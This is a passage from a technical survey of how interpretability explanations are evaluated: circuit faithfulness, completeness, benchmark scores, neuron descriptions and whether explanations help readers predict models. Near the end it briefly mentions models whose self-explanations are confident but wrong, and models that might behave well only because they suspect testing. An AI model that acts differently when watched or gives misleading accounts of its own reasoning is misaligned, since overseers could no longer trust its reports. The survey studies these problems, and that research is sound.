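This near-perfect score is mainly due to how badly the model performs without the component. Setting a component's output to zero can disrupt every later layer, and even a crude reconstruction may do much better. If researchers instead replaced the output with its average value and the loss rose to 4.0, the same reconstruction would recover $0.7/1.0$, or 70%. If the loss rose only to 3.5, the score would be 40%. With all three baselines, the reconstruction lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by about a quarter, since $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$.

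The formula works like Burger's skill score with the damaged model as the reference, so a poor reference produces a high score. Loss recovered also compares predictions with the actual text rather than with the original model's predictions. A reconstruction could improve some predictions and worsen others while leaving the loss at 3.0. It would then recover 100% of the loss without being faithful, just as a student network can match its teacher's accuracy and still disagree with it on many inputs.

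### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a part of a network responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example from language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

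Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the separate units that make up its attention layers, form a circuit that carries out most of the task. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to the repeated name, and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers left all the MLPs running, and the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads alone are not enough.

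They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Let $F$ be the average of this difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name should come next but removes information about which one.

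They set three criteria for a good circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so each head makes a difference in some situation.

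The model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is necessary because a network can have backups. If a network contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, an explanation that includes only one is perfectly faithful but misses half of the mechanism. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the network exposes the omission, because the network can still perform the task without it. Similarly, when the researchers switched off GPT-2's main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

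The circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads with the same function. It failed when they searched for the most damaging set, which produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in some situation.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, shows how little faithfulness reveals by itself. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. If that gap was a shortfall, the simpler circuit achieved about 97% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for the full circuit. Yet removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The effects of the omitted heads probably cancelled out in the average.

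Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score has the same name but measures the share of a graph's inputs that don't come from error terms. A graph could score highly and still omit a backup mechanism that is inactive on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the same name again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

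### The score depends on how the rest is switched off

The 87% figure comes from one way of switching off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

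Switching off individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower it, as did switching off the other heads at every position in the sentence instead of treating each position separately. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

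The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2.5/2.5$, or 100%. Dividing first and then averaging gives $(50\% + 300\%)/2$, or 175%. The first calculation gives the circuit a perfect score even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was faithful on average but not on many individual examples.

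These differences arise partly because the methods test different things. Setting activations to zero removes almost everything a component contributes, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that leads the model to produce a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right one.

Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit. It is included if the test is to set the activation to zero, because that destroys the information. An earlier study had tested three search methods that replace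 activations with those from other inputs, but judged them against the circuit defined by zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by replacement instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues measure faithfulness as "fidelity", the similarity between the altered model's outputs and the full model's. They cite several works for this, including the 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes, the oldest work in their reference list. They therefore use the old measure and its name but cite none of the 1990s papers on rule extraction.

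### One benchmark, two scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to standardize the evaluation of circuits. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full network, $\varnothing$ is the network with every component switched off, and $m$ is the logit difference. This has the same form as loss recovered. To switch off a component, they give it the activation it would have on a specified alternative input, which is the same for every method under test.

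They noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help a model do a task and describing everything that affects its behaviour, including components that make it worse. Their benchmark therefore has two scores. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the network's connections,

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

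The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size perform exactly as the model does. The difference between these measures is close to Zhou's distinction between wanting accurate rules and wanting rules that describe the network.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. The first two columns below are for the indirect-object task on GPT-2. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for this task. In that column, a score of 1 means that a method ranks the circuit's connections perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters.

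| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, activations from the alternative input | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |

The results for the two versions of EAP support Miller and colleagues' warning. The tests for CMD and CPR all used activations from alternative inputs, and the version that had also used such activations to find its circuits did much better. But it did slightly worse at finding the known circuit, so close agreement with a model doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right parts.

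The combined method's two scores must have come from different circuits. By definition, CMD is at least the difference between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43. The circuits that performed best therefore behaved very differently from the model.

CMD also depends little on how well a method does with circuits small enough to read. Because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size, but were perfect from 2% on, would still have a CMD of about 0.01. The calculation gives the random score of 0.75 if circuits recover nothing even with half of the connections.

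Testing circuits at a single small size can give a very different impression of their faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for GPT-2 circuits with 5% of the connections, also found with EAP. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. At this size, the method had not found a faithful circuit even for the sentences it used, so a failure to generalize can't fully explain the lower scores on other sentences.

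The benchmark also tested how well different methods find where a model represents a concept. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's original neurons. These features may still be useful for other purposes, but a feature that people can interpret isn't necessarily a unit that the model uses.

### Simplified transformers on new data

A clearer test of generalization starts with a simplification that agrees with the model on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets, using sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, and measured how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction.

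When those vectors were reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the two models agreed almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original model closely on unfamiliar structures but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so would have made the model look better than it was. A simplification that matches the model on one kind of new data may therefore not match it on another.

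Friedman and colleagues found a smaller gap in models trained on Java functions. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. These figures also exclude characters that the original model predicted incorrectly.

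A simplification may fail on new data because it keeps what varies most in the familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Two dimensions of its internal representation were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard feature better than chance took at least four.

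In Craven's 1996 elevator test, fidelity rose slightly when the traffic changed, probably because the new traffic sent more cases to the easiest part of the tree. This is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' result, in which unfamiliar brackets required the model to use details that the simplification had removed. A test on new data is most informative when the new cases depend on parts of the model that familiar cases rarely use.

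The same concern applies to replacement models. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function and fail on new inputs.

### Reading units then and now

MofN, the 1993 algorithm for extracting rules unit by unit, relied on units that kept the meanings the original rules had given them and were nearly on or nearly off. Neurons in language models usually have no such meanings, so researchers train a transcoder to supply new units. In the 1990s, researchers often changed how they trained the network to make its units easier to read. A transcoder does not change the original network, and researchers can measure the mismatch between the two in the error terms.

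Weights are also harder to interpret now. MofN could discard a group of weak connections once it had shown that they never changed whether a unit fired. In a transcoder with millions of features, even a strong connection has no effect if the features it joins are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest positive connections in a sample joined such features, judging by about 150 million tokens of text, so they use data as well as weights to decide which connections matter. MofN also used data when it removed connections that no training example needed. In both cases, a discarded connection could matter on new inputs.

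Craven noticed that unit-by-unit rules tend to get longer as the network grows, and larger transcoders have a related problem. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. To get a readable graph, they group related features by hand, which adds judgement that the replacement and completeness scores don't measure.

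The units in Towell and Shavlik's networks got their names from the biologists' rules. People or language models name transcoder features by looking at examples of text on which each feature is active, and these names can be wrong. Even for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every pair of two-digit numbers, they at first thought a feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

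## Explanations in words, scored by how well they predict the model

The names people give to transcoder features are explanations in words, and so are the reasons a chatbot gives for its answers. Nobody can run a sentence on a test set, as researchers could with extracted rules. Instead, a person or another model reads the explanation and predicts what the network will do. For a reader $r$ and an explanation $e$, the score is

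$$\Pr_{x \in X}\left[r(x, e) = f_N(x)\right]$$

This is the old fidelity formula with a reader in place of the rules. Researchers call the property it measures simulatability.

### From counting rules to testing readers

Craven's five-input unit shows how much an explanation's score can depend on the reader. Suppose the explanation is "the unit fires when $x_1$ is true, with support from $x_2$, $x_3$ and the absence of $x_5$". A reader who thinks any two of the three supporting conditions are enough will predict all 32 outputs correctly. A reader who thinks all three are necessary, or that one is enough, will predict 26 correctly (81%).

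In the 1990s, researchers measured fidelity by running the rules, and measured comprehensibility separately by counting rules, nodes and conditions. A computer applies a 14-of-28 test without error, so including one could raise Trepan's fidelity even if few people could use it. If readers had to apply the rules themselves, their mistakes would lower the score. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network's own weights describe it with perfect fidelity, but no person can predict anything from them.

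Counting can also rank explanations badly. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned attributions into short sentences. A language model read each one and predicted how another model would answer a different question about the same passage. With Llama 3 as the explained model, naming the most important sentence of the passage raised exact matches by 16.9 percentage points. Naming the most important word, which is shorter, lowered them by 0.3 points. Naming both raised them by 8.9 points, and a more fluent rewrite of the attribution raised them by only 1.7.

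If readers predict the model badly, the explanation may be wrong or merely hard to use, and a single score can't distinguish the two. Craven's curves of fidelity against tree size kept accuracy separate from ease of use.

### People predicting with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of test with undergraduates. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

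The researchers chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them, as Poché and colleagues did later. This kept students from succeeding by giving the correct label. Students also had to make a prediction for every input, whereas those in the 2018 study of anchors could answer "I don't know".

The tests covered LIME, anchors and three other methods. One shows how to change the input step by step until the output flips ("decision boundary"), and one shows a similar known example ("prototype"). The last combines all four. The models classified film reviews and predicted income from census records. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by data and then by type of test:

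| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on income and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would appear significant by chance. The prototype method is also a separate network that classifies by similarity to stored examples, so its result isn't evidence for post-hoc explanations. The study was small, with 39 tests, and most of the changes have a margin of error of 8 to 13 points. No group repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice could account for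 some of the gains.

One failure shows why an anchor may not help with an altered input. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and couldn't help the students predict how the model would rate the new version.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. The combined explanations had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on accuracy.

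### Predicting a neuron from its description

The same approach works for a single unit inside a network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated it with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe the roles of three models. The subject model contains the neuron. The explainer receives text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The simulator uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

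Towell and Shavlik had to assume that a unit's label still fitted after training, whereas this score tests whether a label fits. Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

A high score can also hide an error. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "stop" 20 times, eight times after "don't", four times after "won't" and eight times elsewhere. If activations are simply on or off, the candidate descriptions score as follows:

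| Description | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 60% | 100% | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 67% | 0.81 |

The narrow description scores higher here. But if the descriptions are scored only on passages where the feature is active, and "stop" never appears elsewhere in those passages, the broad description has a correlation of 1 because the text contains no counterexamples. This is probably why EleutherAI finds the method biased towards recall. As with Trepan and LIME, which description scores higher depends on the choice of inputs.

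*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to the same GPT-4 descriptions. It checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts its description covered and no others, and whether the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal support. A correlation score does not measure such effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences.

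In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together, one to describe a list of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, whereas always predicting the average would account for none.

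That score measures how much the second model can recover, which may differ from what a person can learn. The objective doesn't stop the two models from developing a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and penalizing drift. The descriptions still contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention.

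### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues studied the reasons that language models give for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test is whether it does. Language models write follow-up questions to suit each explanation, and readers infer the model's answer wherever the explanation implies one. With $C^*$ for the follow-up questions on which they can do so, $h(x')$ for the inferred answer and $o_{x'}$ for the model's actual answer,

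$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(x', x'')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two different questions in $C^*$.

Precision here is similar to a rule's precision, except that a reader decides whether the explanation applies. Generality is the counterpart of coverage, but it measures the variety of questions an explanation applies to rather than the share of inputs. An explanation that applies to only two very different questions can therefore have higher generality than one that applies to thousands of similar ones. The share of follow-up questions that readers could answer from the explanation, 59% on one task, is closer to coverage. But language models wrote those questions to fit the explanations, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an explanation would apply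 in ordinary use.

On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations.

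As a check, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so readers were using the explanations. The study didn't measure how well readers could predict the models without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as hard, a reader who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would match the models 76% of the time, close to the average precision of 80%. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people prefer, the models were right 67% of the time but precision was 89%, so correct answers alone can't explain that result.

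Readers also have to fill gaps with their own knowledge. If an explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks", a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will infer that pigs can use chopsticks. A model that lacks the fact that pigs are omnivores may answer no and still be consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues decided that readers should rely on human knowledge, since testing what the model treats as true for every question would take too long. Some of the measured errors therefore come from facts the model lacks rather than from faults in its explanations.

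Open-ended answers are harder to score because many different summaries of a document can fit the same explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has the reader infer a set of possible outputs, and counts a success if the model's real output is among them. A vague explanation would succeed by allowing almost any output, so the method counts only cases in which the explanation greatly narrows the set.

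### Explanations that give away the answer

Predicting the output that an explanation is about can be trivial for readers, because LIME's explanations include a predicted probability and a model's written reasons often state its answer. Hase and Bansal avoid this by testing readers on inputs other than the one explained, as do Chen and colleagues.

The other inputs used to test an explanation are sometimes too similar to the original. In Hong and Roth's study of passages, step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while reasons written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4. But the original and follow-up questions came from the same passage. In one published example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the reader hardly had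 to infer anything about the model.

Hong and Roth checked for this by giving the reader one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 for the other models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from help with the passage that would help predict any competent model.

### Readers who already know the answer

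A reader who knows the subject can predict an accurate model's answers without any explanation. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, notes that an explanation could help by supplying such knowledge, even if the method that produced it used no information about the model's internals. It also tests readers on questions from a different distribution than the examples they see, so that they can't succeed just by interpolating between known answers.

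The most direct remedy is to subtract what readers can do without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the reader's accuracy with or without the explanation. This has the same form as kappa, with the uninformed reader in place of chance agreement. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 30%. It is also 30% if accuracy rises from 98% to 98.6%, so the score needs the two accuracies beside it.

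The study tested 18 language models on medical, business and ethical decisions. The follow-up cases were mostly real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs in Hase and Bansal's text test. The readers were five language models, some of them among the 18. Every model's explanations helped the readers predict its answers, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%. Part of the shortfall from 100% was unavoidable because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For one model with a gain of 36%, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question could have reached only 78%.

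Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Stanton and colleagues had used a second teacher as a similar control for student networks. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues emphasize this difference, which appeared in all five families, as evidence that a model can supply information about itself that other models can't. But the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what readers learned was a sensible reason for the answer that another model could have written.

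Some explanations also did much worse than the average. Between about 6% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

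Language models can replace human readers in these tests at low cost, but the results are valid only if the models read as people do. Chen and colleagues used kappa to measure how well GPT-4's answers agreed with people's. On the factual questions, kappa was 0.50 between pairs of people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. On the preference task, it was 0.27 between pairs of people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though people agreed little on the preference task.

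Hong and Roth (2026) tested prediction directly, with less reassuring results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such a small gain in accuracy with a large gain in confidence could be worse than no explanation for a user deciding whether to rely on a model.

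Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 30 points for a weaker reader and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are probably not comparable with the human one. People had to guess, but the weaker model could decline to answer, which counted as a failure. This presumably explains why its accuracy without explanations was at most about 40% on one type of yes-or-no question, below what guessing would achieve. If so, an explanation that merely got the model to answer would raise its score. The model readers also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

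### Predicting unexpected behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from mistakes and oddities that language models produced on ordinary prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A reader sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour.

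The study then gave readers one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them, a natural language autoencoder of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. Each score below is the probability that a reader ranks an edit that matters above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

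| Reader | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers predict the network's behaviour, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the language autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for only three. A description can therefore contain a lot of information about a network's state without helping much to predict what the network will do.

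The models' own explanations didn't help here either, in contrast to Mayne and colleagues' result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference, since a model can more easily give its reasons for classifying a patient record than for an odd mistake. They also used the results of thousands of such experiments to train models to explain themselves. The trained explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. They helped weak readers but misled strong ones, so the same explanation can have a positive or a negative score depending on who reads it.

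Training a model to score well on such tests may also produce a narrow skill. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 points when the prompt contained a planted hint, but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can query the model could skip the explanation and try the edit. They treat their test as a proxy for questions that no edit can clearly answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.
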